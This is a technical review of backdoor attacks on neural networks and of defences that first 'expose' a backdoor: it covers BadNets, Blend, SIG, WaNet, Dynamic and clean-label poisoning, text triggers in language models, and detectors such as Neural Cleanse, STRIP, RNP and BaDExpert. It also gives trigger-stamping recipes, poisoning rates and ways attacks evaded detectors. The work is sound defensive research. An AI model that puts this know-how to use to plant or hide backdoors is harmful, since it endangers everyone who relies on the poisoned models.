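# Exposing backdoors before defending against them: fine-tuning, pruning and weight perturbation of suspect neural networks

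## Backdoors and the idea of exposing them first

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a word, a writing style or another condition the attacker chooses. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a classifier of US street signs that read signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. A buyer's ordinary tests on held-out examples do not catch this backdoor, because those examples contain no Post-it notes and the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

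Backdoor exposure is a preparatory step in defending against backdoor attacks. The defender alters a copy of the suspect network to suppress its normal function while preserving any backdoor function, then runs detectors or removal methods. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) named this step in *Expose Before You Defend* and compared four ways of carrying it out.

### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who could add only a few samples to the training set and knew neither the rest of it nor the model. Against a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 samples, about 50 poisoned samples that shared a pattern were enough for the attack to work more than 90% of the time.

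Outsourced training gives the attacker many more options. The contractor can add samples, change the learning rate or, as Gu and colleagues point out, set the weights by hand, as long as the finished network has the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy check. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a popular pretrained model and post it to a public repository for others to download. The backdoor can survive retraining for a new task. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign network on Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models it builds on. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of a multi-year programme at the US intelligence research agency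 IARPA.

For images, the usual recipe for stamping a trigger on a clean image x is

x_b = x ⊙ (1 − m) + Δ ⊙ m

Here x_b is the triggered image, Δ is the pattern, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For example, the trigger could be a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner of a 28 × 28 grey-scale digit with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mask is 1 on the square's 16 pixels and 0 on the other 768. A pixel of value 0.2 inside the square becomes 0.2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and pixels outside it keep their values. A fractional mask makes the trigger translucent. At m = 0.2, a pixel of value 0.5 under a white pattern becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6.

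In the basic attack, the attacker stamps a share of the training images (often 10% in experiments), changes their labels to the target label, which is the class that triggered inputs should receive, and trains as usual. Two figures describe the result. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output, leaving out inputs that truly belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

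ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where f is the model, T stamps the trigger and y is the true class. The condition matters. With ten equally common classes, a perfect and entirely harmless model would otherwise score 10%. The ten backdoored classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had ASRs between 92% and 100% and CAs of about 91% to 92%.

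### The attacks that recur

Attacks on images differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets uses an opaque patch, as in the digit example. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint image over the picture, so its mask is wide but weak. Both fit the formula above.

Several later attacks fit it badly. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduces SIG, which adds a weak sine wave v(i, j) = A sin(2πjf/w) to the pixel values. Here j is the pixel's column, w is the image width, A is the strength of the wave and f is the number of cycles across the image. The paper's traffic-sign tests used A = 20 and f = 6. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern. In the paper's tests, human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images for WaNet, against less than 8% for patch, blend, sine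 and reflection triggers.

The Dynamic attack uses a separate trigger for each image, based on the image itself. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network to produce these triggers and trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99% of images with their own trigger, while the classifier correctly classified 88% of images with another image's trigger.

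Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels on poisoned samples. Relabelled samples are fairly easy to spot. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images and ranked the set by a small trusted classifier's loss, about 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were visibly mislabelled. Their alternative poisons only images of the target class, after distorting each one enough that the trigger becomes the easier cue to learn. SIG was also originally a clean-label attack, but it needed many poisoned samples. In Barni and colleagues' digit tests, it weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class's samples carried the signal. Li and colleagues changed the labels in all their image attacks, so their results for these two attacks are not direct evidence about clean-label poisoning.

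An attacker who holds the finished model can also tamper with its weights. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack that optimises only the embedding, or numerical representation, of a single trigger word. The text triggers it lists include the nonsense token "cf" in front of a film review, a stray sentence about watching a 3D movie, a sentence recast in a particular grammatical structure, and an exam question put into mock-Elizabethan English. A defender might find the first two by deleting words and watching the output, but this method does not work for triggers based on syntax or style.

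In most experiments, the backdoor sends every triggered input to one target label (all-to-one). In an all-to-all attack, the output depends on the true class, so that class y goes to class y + 1, for instance, and a defender has no single target label to find.

### The defender's tasks, and two standard tools

Defences usually assume that the defender has full access to the model's weights and a small set of trusted clean samples, called the defence data. Li and colleagues allow a set about 1% the size of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10), drawn from the same distribution as the training and test data. The defender has no poisoned samples and does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker may have controlled the entire training process.

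A defender may want to tell whether a model has a backdoor, tell whether a single input contains the trigger, reconstruct the trigger, or remove the backdoor without badly harming normal performance. Removal is the furthest from being solved. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that complete removal was still an unsolved problem. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a treated model was clean. Two tools from 2019 are common reference points for the other tasks, and Li and colleagues run both on exposed models.

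Neural Cleanse judges models and reconstructs triggers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. If a 16-pixel square turns any digit into a 4, then a change of 16 pixels is enough to reach class 4 from anywhere, whereas reaching class 5 from everywhere should take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, made this into a search. For each label y_t in turn, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

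loss(y_t, f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + Δ ⊙ m)) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. The loss term is small when the pattern sends every image to y_t. The term |m|, the sum of the mask's entries (its L1 norm), penalises large triggers, and the method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still change class.

The method then looks for a label whose trigger is suspiciously small. For each label, it divides the distance between the trigger's norm and the median norm by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags the label if the result, called the anomaly index, exceeds 2 and the norm is below the median. If the median norm is 100 and the median distance is 10, a label with a norm of 16 scores 84/14.8, or about 5.7.

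In the original tests, all six infected models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. For the digit model, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the true one and slightly smaller, with a norm of 12 compared with 16. But in a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 uninfected labels besides the infected one, and a full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Some labels are easier to reach than others even without an attack. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for exploitable shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds.

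The trigger formula also limits what Neural Cleanse can detect. Neural Cleanse searches for one small patch that works on every image. A Dynamic backdoor has no such patch, so Nguyen and Tran's Dynamic models passed the test easily. WaNet networks trained on warped images in the standard way learned pixel-level artefacts that Neural Cleanse could detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore added randomly warped images with correct labels to the training set, and the resulting models passed the test.

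The search can fail even on the kind of patches Wang and colleagues designed it for. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it sometimes gets stuck in a local minimum, and that on CIFAR-10 it can return a "trigger" that works because it looks like an actual aeroplane. Neural Cleanse has stayed in use despite these failures, and *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) still ranks classes by the size of the recovered mask.

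STRIP judges inputs while the model is in service, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. As Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe it, the defender blends the incoming image with N randomly drawn clean images, feeds all the blends to the model, and computes the average entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_n,i log₂ y_n,i

where y_n,i is the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth blend. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one class and rises as the probability spreads. In their digit example, a clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produced quite different predictions. The same 8 with a trigger square in the corner came out as a 7, the target label, every time. Low entropy therefore marks a triggered input.

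The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and choosing the cut-off that would wrongly reject, say, 1% of the images. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed no triggered CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign images and at most 1.85% of triggered digits. The method works because the trigger overrides the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues concede that it appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain source classes. The Dynamic attack, whose triggers do not carry over from one image to another, also defeats it.

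### Exposure as a map

The aeroplane shows why exposing a backdoor first can help. Neural Cleanse searched for a planted shortcut but found a feature of the normal task, because a trained classifier has many legitimate ways to reach each class. Removing the normal task first should make such a search less likely to return a legitimate feature as a trigger.

Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once, with parameters θ_c for the clean task and θ_b for the backdoor task, and define exposure as a map

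Φ: f(·; θ_c ∪ θ_b) → f(·; θ_b)

from the model as received to an exposed model that keeps only the backdoor function. The exposed model is for analysis; nobody would deploy it, since it can no longer do its job. If the exposure has worked, CA is low and ASR is almost what it was. The defender cannot look for θ_b directly, having no triggered samples, but does have clean ones. So the work goes into θ_c: damage whatever the clean samples depend on, and see what is left.

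This requires separability, the assumption that the normal and backdoor functions rely on largely different weights or features. Li and colleagues argue that attackers design the two functions to be independent, because a backdoor that disturbed normal accuracy would reveal the attack. That seems right about behaviour, but it is a weaker argument about weights, since one neuron can serve both tasks without harming either. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that θ_c and θ_b may overlap.

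Some direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images. When they kept the top 1% and set the rest to zero, the attack still worked, so a small part of the layer was enough to carry the backdoor. The normal task may also use those neurons, since their average activation in the traffic-sign model was 304 on triggered images but still 43 on clean ones. Backdoors with input-specific triggers look harder to separate from the normal task. When Nguyen and Tran pruned the neurons of their Dynamic models that stayed dormant on clean images, clean accuracy was never substantially higher than ASR. Separability is probably best treated as a matter of degree that varies with the attack.

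Li and colleagues divide the techniques by what the defender manipulates. Data-level techniques train the model further on chosen samples or labels. Clean unlearning (CUL) uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on clean data, and confusion fine-tuning (CFT) uses deliberately wrong labels. Model-level techniques edit the network through pruning or through adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which makes bounded changes to the weights.

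Fine-tuning, pruning and perturbation were all used to remove backdoors before anyone used them to expose backdoors. Removal should leave clean accuracy (CA) high and the attack success rate (ASR) low, while exposure should leave CA low and ASR high.

| Operation | Used to expose | Used to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train on clean images with wrong labels, so that the normal task decays | Train on clean images with correct labels, so that the normal task survives and the backdoor fades |
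| Pruning | Cut the neurons that clean images depend on | Cut the neurons that stay dormant on clean images |
| Weight perturbation | Shift the weights to raise the loss on clean data, and study the shifted model | Use such shifts to find unusually sensitive neurons, then cut those |

Fine-tuning or pruning a suspect model can either expose a backdoor or weaken it, depending on which labels are used or which neurons are cut. A defender who fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled data as a precaution, and tests it for backdoors afterwards, may have weakened the behaviour the test is meant to detect without removing it.

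## Forgetting the normal task by gradient ascent

Clean unlearning (CUL) exposes a backdoor by changing a model's weights to raise its loss on clean data, where ordinary training would lower it. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and CUL raises it until the model can no longer do its normal task. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique as the first half of a backdoor removal method, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP). Li and colleagues (2024), a team with the same lead author, gave it its present name and made it one of their four exposure techniques.

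### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 500 clean, correctly labelled images. The loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is 0 when the model is certain and right, and about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. At each step the defender computes the average loss L on a batch of images and moves every weight a little way uphill:

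θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus.

In the RNP experiments, Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, so one epoch (a pass through the 500 images) took four steps. Unlearning took 5 to 15 epochs, or roughly 20 to 60 steps, compared with about 78,000 steps to train the same networks.

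The defender stops when CA falls below 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, or when the loss passes 40. The loss limit is a safeguard, because cross-entropy has no upper bound. At a loss of 40, the correct class gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. When Li and colleagues stopped after 15 epochs instead of 10, the repaired models lost a good deal of clean accuracy for four of five attacks, and ASR fell no further. They suspect that exploding gradients caused the damage.

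The collapse can be very quick. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) reports one run on a network with a Blend backdoor in which test accuracy fell from 88.76% to 27.98% after one epoch and 4.18% after two. Accuracy on the defence data was still 46.6% at that point, so a stopping rule based only on the defence data can end the run much too late.

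The objective printed in the 2024 paper does not match this procedure. It asks for the weights θ_c that maximise the average of

|L − γ|

over the clean images, where γ is the loss threshold of 40. A working classifier starts with a loss near 0, so |L − γ| starts near 40 and can grow only if the loss falls even further. A defender who followed the formula would be training the model in the ordinary way. Minimising the expression would raise the loss to 40 and hold it there, which is perhaps what Li and colleagues intended.

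The loop in the paper's algorithm has its condition backwards too. It runs while CA is at or below the minimum or the loss is at or above γ. A newly received model meets neither condition, so the loop never starts. The paper's appendix does describe gradient ascent with the stopping rule above, and the 2023 paper gives a formula that agrees with it:

max over θ of the average of L(f(x; θ), y)

where x is a clean image, y its correct label and f the model. This version also ranges over all the weights. The 2024 formula ranges only over θ_c, the weights for the clean task, which the defender has no way of picking out.

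### Why the backdoor survives

A model with two features is enough to show why the trigger still works afterwards. Suppose a classifier has to decide only whether an image belongs to the target class. Feature c stands for ordinary image content and equals 1 on every input. Feature t equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The target-class score, or logit, is

z = w_c·c + w_t·t, with w_c = −2 and w_t = 8

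and the probability of the target class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A clean image has z = −2 and a target probability of 0.12. A triggered image has z = 6 and a target probability of 0.998.

Now run gradient ascent on clean images from other classes. Their loss is −log(1 − σ(z)), and its derivatives are

∂L/∂w_c = σ(z)·c and ∂L/∂w_t = σ(z)·t

On clean images t = 0, so the second derivative is zero however large the loss becomes, and ascent increases only the clean weight. Once w_c has risen from −2 to 2, a clean image has a target probability of 0.88, so the model misclassifies it. A triggered image has z = 10 and is still assigned to the target class. The first derivative approaches 1 as the model gets worse, so the steps get larger, whereas in ordinary training they shrink as the model improves.

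Real backdoor features are rarely at exactly zero on clean images. The activations Wang and colleagues measured in their traffic-sign network would correspond to a t of about 0.14. So suppose clean images have t = 0.2. The derivative for the trigger weight is then 0.2·σ(z), so it moves a fifth as far as the clean weight. When w_c has risen by 4, w_t has risen by 0.8.

| Case | w_c | w_t | Target probability, clean image | Target probability, triggered image |
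|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean t = 0, before ascent | −2 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Clean t = 0, after ascent | 2 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Clean t = 0.2, before ascent | −2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| Clean t = 0.2, after ascent | 2 | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.99998 |

Here the leak makes the backdoor stronger. Clean images that truly belong to the target class weaken it, because raising their loss lowers the target score and the trigger weight. With ten equally common classes, nine images in ten push the trigger weight up and one pushes it down. A defence set made up mostly of target-class images could therefore weaken the backdoor. Min and colleagues argue similarly that in full networks, changing the backdoor weights is one way to raise an image's loss, whether or not its label is the target, so ascent may change them.

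In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared clean unlearning on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with gradient ascent on triggered images, which a real defender does not have. The neurons whose weights changed most under one procedure also tended to change most under the other. During clean unlearning, activations on triggered images rose, while activations on clean images barely moved. Lin and colleagues infer that clean accuracy collapses because the stronger backdoor activations suppress the function of the clean ones.

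In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning largely preserves the backdoor neurons. That seems right about what the neurons do but wrong about their weights, at least in the late convolutional layers that Lin and colleagues examined.

The two-feature argument also assumes that the backdoor already works when the defender receives the model. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describe attacks that unlearning activates.

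### Two properties of exposed models

Li and colleagues attribute two properties to exposed models. Backdoor feature dominance means that backdoor features account for most of what the model still does. Backdoor label consistency means that the model gives the target label to any input, with or without the trigger. Both appear in the two-feature model, where raising w_c raises the target score of every input, so clean images end up in the target class.

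Label consistency offers a cheap way to find the target label. The defender gives clean images to the unlearned model and notes which class it predicts. In the 2023 tests this identified the right label 100% of the time for each of ten attacks, while Neural Cleanse on the original models managed 65% for BadNets and 15% for SIG. (Whether drift to one label proves that there is a backdoor is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

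The two-feature model has only one wrong class, so it cannot explain why the drift goes to the target label in particular. With ten classes, ascent could push a picture of a cat into any of nine wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor class emerges naturally as the clean neurons lose their function. The results of Lin and colleagues point to a more active process, in which ascent strengthens the network's already strong weights to the target class because this raises the loss quickly.

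The drift can also be incomplete. A model that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10's balanced test set. The network that Min and colleagues followed scored 4.18% after two epochs, so it must have assigned more than half of the target-class images to other classes. Ascent should have this effect, since it raises the loss on those images too. At the end of the run, the output neurons for class 0, the target class, and class 6 stood out among the ten for how much their weights had changed. Min and colleagues treat both as suspicious, but class 6 may have stood out only because the network assigned the misclassified target-class images to it.

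### Recovery through a mask on whole filters

The second half of RNP restores the normal task in a way that shows which parts of the network served the backdoor. It works on filters. A filter is a block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input to produce one output channel. The defender keeps the unlearned weights θ̂ fixed and assigns each filter a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all of its weights. These numbers form the mask m. They all start at 1, and the defender then adjusts them to lower the loss on the same 500 images:

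min over m of the average of L(f(x; m ⊙ θ̂), y)

After each step, the defender clips all values to the range 0 to 1. Li and colleagues ran this for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.2.

The mask has to be coarser than the unlearning, because if recovery could adjust weights one by one, it would reverse the unlearning and return the model to roughly where it started, with the backdoor intact. In ResNet-18, the network in most of these tests, a typical filter in an early layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Ascent changes each of them separately, but recovery learns only one mask value for the whole filter.

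Li and colleagues tested fine and coarse versions of both unlearning and recovery on a BadNets model. Two fine steps or two coarse steps hardly affected the backdoor features. Coarse unlearning with fine recovery reduced them in the deep layers but left them in the shallow ones. Only fine unlearning with coarse recovery removed them from all layers.

In their explanation, recovery cannot fully repair the damaged clean filters, so the network reuses the backdoor filters to compensate, and the backdoor filters' mask values fall towards zero in the process. Measurements by Lin and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, in which the filters that favour the target class cause much of the error on clean images after unlearning, so turning them down lowers the loss quickly.

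On either reading, RNP can find a backdoor filter only if the filter responds at least slightly to clean images. In the two-feature model after ascent, the gradient for the trigger feature's mask value is σ(z)·w_t·t. With t = 0.2, this is 0.98 × 8.8 × 0.2, or about 1.7, and the mask value falls quickly. With t = 0, the gradient is zero, so the mask value stays at 1 and the defender never finds the trigger feature. RNP therefore needs some overlap between the normal and backdoor functions, even though the argument for exposing backdoors is simplest when they don't overlap.

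RNP needs both its unlearning and recovery steps. When Li and colleagues skipped unlearning, the BadNets model kept an ASR of 100%, presumably because it already classified the 500 images well, so training barely changed the mask. When they skipped recovery and pruned the unlearned model directly, ASR fell to 0%, but CA also fell, to 40.5%.

Their advice for pruning without recovery was to cut the neurons that unlearning had changed least, on the theory that unlearning changes only clean neurons. Lin and colleagues instead took the 15% of neurons that had changed most and, in the original model, zeroed the 70% of their weights that had changed most. On BadNets this also brought ASR to 0 and left CA at about 81% before any fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had five times as much clean data, so the comparison is not exact, but it favours their view of which neurons carry the backdoor.

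### Pruning the marked neurons

Once the mask has settled, the defender picks a threshold and cuts every filter whose value is not above it. The cuts are made in the original model, so the surviving filters keep the weights they had before unlearning. Li and colleagues count the pruned units as neurons and report these results for a BadNets model:

| Mask threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR (%) | CA (%) |
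|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 93.40 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 93.39 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.50 | 92.84 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81 | 92.80 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.20 | 92.22 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0 | 91.17 |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0 | 86.92 |

Pruning 41 neurons cut ASR from 100% to 0.20% and lowered clean accuracy (CA) by little more than one point. But most of the improvement came between 23 and 41 neurons. A defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR and has to choose the threshold from CA alone. Li and colleagues pruned until CA had dropped by about two points. A defender who allowed a drop of only one point would have stopped at 23 neurons, when the attack still worked 81% of the time.

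Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.34% to 5.03%. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a 2021 method that cuts the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes, reduced it to 14.25%. ANP did better on three attacks: Trojan, Dynamic and one that plants its backdoor by perturbing weights. Much of the gap between the averages comes from feature collision, an attack that makes poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's internal features. Its ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP. Without that attack, the averages are 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP.

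Other groups have since run both methods on CIFAR-10 as baselines for their own. The most recent rerun in the table is from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | Clean data | Attacks | RNP: average ASR (%) | RNP: change in CA (points) | ANP: average ASR (%) | ANP: change in CA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
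| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 1% | 12 | 5.03 | −1.36 | 14.25 | −2.90 |
| Min and colleagues, 2024 | 1% | 12 | 6.60 | −9.61 | 13.96 | −4.87 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | 5% | 8 | 29.28 | −2.35 | 36.53 | −0.32 |
| Iwahana and colleagues, 2025 | 5% | 6 | 62.65 | −0.17 | 49.34 | −3.85 |

None of the reruns matched the original low ASR and nearly intact CA. Min and colleagues got a low ASR, but CA fell by almost ten points. In the rerun by Iwahana and colleagues, CA barely fell but most of the attacks still worked, as one would expect if the threshold pruned too little. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, RNP left SIG's ASR unchanged at 98.27%.

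These differences probably depend as much on the choice of threshold as on the quality of the mask. The dataset also matters. Iwahana and colleagues found that RNP did much better than ANP on traffic signs (14.45% against 59.39%) and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes (11.24% against 80.92%). The most extreme result comes from an incomplete run. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) reports that RNP left CA at about 10% and the ASR of BadNets at 100%, as in an exposed model that never recovered.

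In the 2023 tests, using more clean data lowered ASR for most attacks but also lowered CA. In the worst cases, CA fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when the defence data grew to 10% of the training set. The drop was largest for Dynamic and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. Li and colleagues conjecture that triggers covering the whole image are easy to confuse with clean features, so using more defence images leads RNP to prune clean neurons by accident.

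Lightly poisoned models are harder still. RNP left the BadNets model with a CA of 92.22% when 5,000 images were poisoned, 84.8% with 500, and only 56.32% with 250. Fine-tuning raised the last figure to 77.29%. Li and colleagues think that a backdoor learned from few examples is better hidden among the clean neurons. Attackers already have good reason to poison lightly, since fewer poisoned images are harder to spot.

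### From RNP to Recover-Pruning

Recover-Pruning, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the second half of RNP but lets the defender produce the exposed model with any of the four exposure techniques. The defender then learns a mask on the exposed model by lowering the loss on the defence data, picks a threshold (values between 0.4 and 0.7 worked best), and prunes the original model's neurons whose mask values fall below it. With clean unlearning as the first step, this reduced the average ASR over ten CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.94% to 1.65%, while CA fell from 91.87% to 91.36%.

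The 2024 paper is less clear about how coarse the mask should be. It describes a mask with the same dimension as the exposed model's parameters. Taken literally, this mask would give every weight its own value and lose the coarseness that RNP relied on. It could still only shrink weights, so it could not fully reverse the unlearning. For the language model BERT, Li and colleagues put the mask on the LayerNorm layers, which rescale each internal feature by a single number. That is closer to RNP's one value per filter.

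The two papers also differ on how much the first step contributes. In the 2023 paper, recovery and pruning without unlearning left ASR at 100% for BadNets and 99.85% for Dynamic. In the 2024 paper, Recover-Pruning without any exposure step left ASR at 30.70% and 16.22% for the same two attacks, and at 7.53% on average over all ten. The later paper does not explain the difference. If its figures are right, the mask can find many backdoor neurons without the exposure step, and that step contributes less than the 2023 experiments implied.

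## Fine-tuning on wrong labels

Clean unlearning trains a model away from the right answers without training it towards any others. Confusion fine-tuning (CFT) assigns each clean image a wrong label and trains the model to produce it. Apart from the labels, this is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises the loss.

Fine-tuning a suspect network on wrong labels can isolate a backdoor, because the network loses its normal task before it loses the backdoor. Correctly labelled data tend to weaken the backdoor instead, though not reliably. A defender can also train the network on a second backdoor with a known trigger. The unknown trigger may then produce the same behaviour as the known one, which further training can correct.

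### Correct labels

A well-trained model has little left to learn from correctly labelled data. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is p − q, where p is the model's probability for that class and q is 1 if the class is the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a cat. With the label "cat", the gradient on the cat score is −0.01, so the picture barely changes the weights. With the label "deer", the gradient is about a hundred times as large, at 0.99 on the cat score and close to −1 on the deer score.

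Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, argue for this reason that ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects a backdoor. They measure success by fidelity, the difference between CA and ASR after treatment, divided by CA before treatment. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, continued training on clean data a tenth the size of the training set reached a fidelity of only 40%. Unless CA fell sharply, the attack still worked on more than half of the triggered images.

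Results on language models vary widely. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three backdoored models on clean data. The average ASR fell from 96% to 41% on Mistral-7B, but only from 95% to 90% on Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 90% on Qwen2.5-7B. Even on Mistral, the ASR of a one-word trigger fell from 90.2% to 1.6%, while that of a paragraph-long trigger stayed at 100%.

Larger fine-tuning steps do more damage to both the backdoor and everything else the network has learned. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on 2,000 correctly labelled images at a starting learning rate of 0.1. Clean accuracy fell to about 0% in the first epoch or two and then climbed back to about 80%, and the backdoor was weaker afterwards. Because the labels were correct, the collapse must have come from the size of the steps.

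### The backdoor expert

BaDExpert is a detector for triggered inputs that works while the model is in service. The defender starts by copying the suspect model and fine-tuning the copy on clean images whose labels are all off by one:

y′ = (y + 1) mod C

where C is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, cats (class 3) become deer (class 4), and trucks (class 9) become aeroplanes (class 0). Xie and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 128 for a single epoch. With 2,000 images, that is only 16 steps.

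The model produced by this gentle fine-tuning on wrong labels is called a backdoor expert. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the training lowered clean accuracy by about 50 percentage points and left the attack success rate almost unchanged. As in clean unlearning, training on images without the trigger has little direct effect on the backdoor.

The defender keeps the original model in service and compares its predictions with the expert's. Suppose the target label is "dog". Both models classify a cat image with the trigger as a dog, because the expert still has the backdoor. The original classifies a clean cat image as a cat, but the expert probably classifies it as something else, such as a deer. Agreement between the two models therefore suggests a trigger. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method does not require assumptions about what the trigger looks like. The defender also does not need to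 know the target label.

Taken literally, this rule would reject far too many clean inputs. An expert that has lost 50 points of CA still classifies more than 40% of clean images correctly, and on nearly all of these it agrees with the original. Xie and colleagues therefore use the expert's confidence. If ỹ is the original model's prediction for an input x, the defender rejects x when

Conf_B(ỹ | x) ≥ τ

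where Conf_B is the probability that the expert gives to ỹ and τ is a threshold. Partial forgetting is enough for this test as long as the expert is less confident on clean images than on triggered ones.

### Adding a normally fine-tuned model

BaDExpert also uses a third model, M′, which the defender makes by fine-tuning another copy on the correct labels at the much higher rate of 0.1. M′ should behave in the opposite way to the expert, with high confidence in the original's prediction on clean inputs and low confidence on triggered ones. The defender combines the two in a score and rejects inputs that score low:

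score = Conf_M′(ỹ | x) / Conf_B(ỹ | x)

Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics that makes the likelihood ratio the best test for deciding between two known distributions. This holds only if each model's confidence is a true probability under its own distribution, clean or backdoored. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, so in their experiments they used a modified score:

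score = min( Conf_M′ / (γ·Conf_B), (1 − Conf_B) / max(γ − Conf_M′, 10⁻⁸) )

with γ = 0.5. The second term catches triggered inputs on which M′ has only partly lost the backdoor. Some invented confidences show the difference:

| Input | Conf_B | Conf_M′ | Simple score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 16 |
| Ordinary triggered image | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
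| Difficult clean image | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Triggered image, backdoor partly intact in M′ | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The simple score cannot separate the last two images. The modified score gives the triggered one about the same value as an ordinary triggered image.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. BaDExpert averaged 99.0% over the 12 attacks. Its lowest score was 96.1%, on ISSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger. STRIP averaged 70.2% in the same tests and did no better than guessing on Blend, SIG and WaNet.

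For the other figures, they set the threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs and counted every rejected clean input as an error. A triggered input counted as a successful attack only if it fooled the original model and passed the detector.

| Attack | AUROC (%) | ASR without defence (%) | ASR with BaDExpert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Blend | 99.2 | 91.9 | 11.4 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 99.0 | 99.9 | 10.6 |
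| SIG | 99.8 | 82.7 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic | 99.1 | 99.1 | 16.3 |
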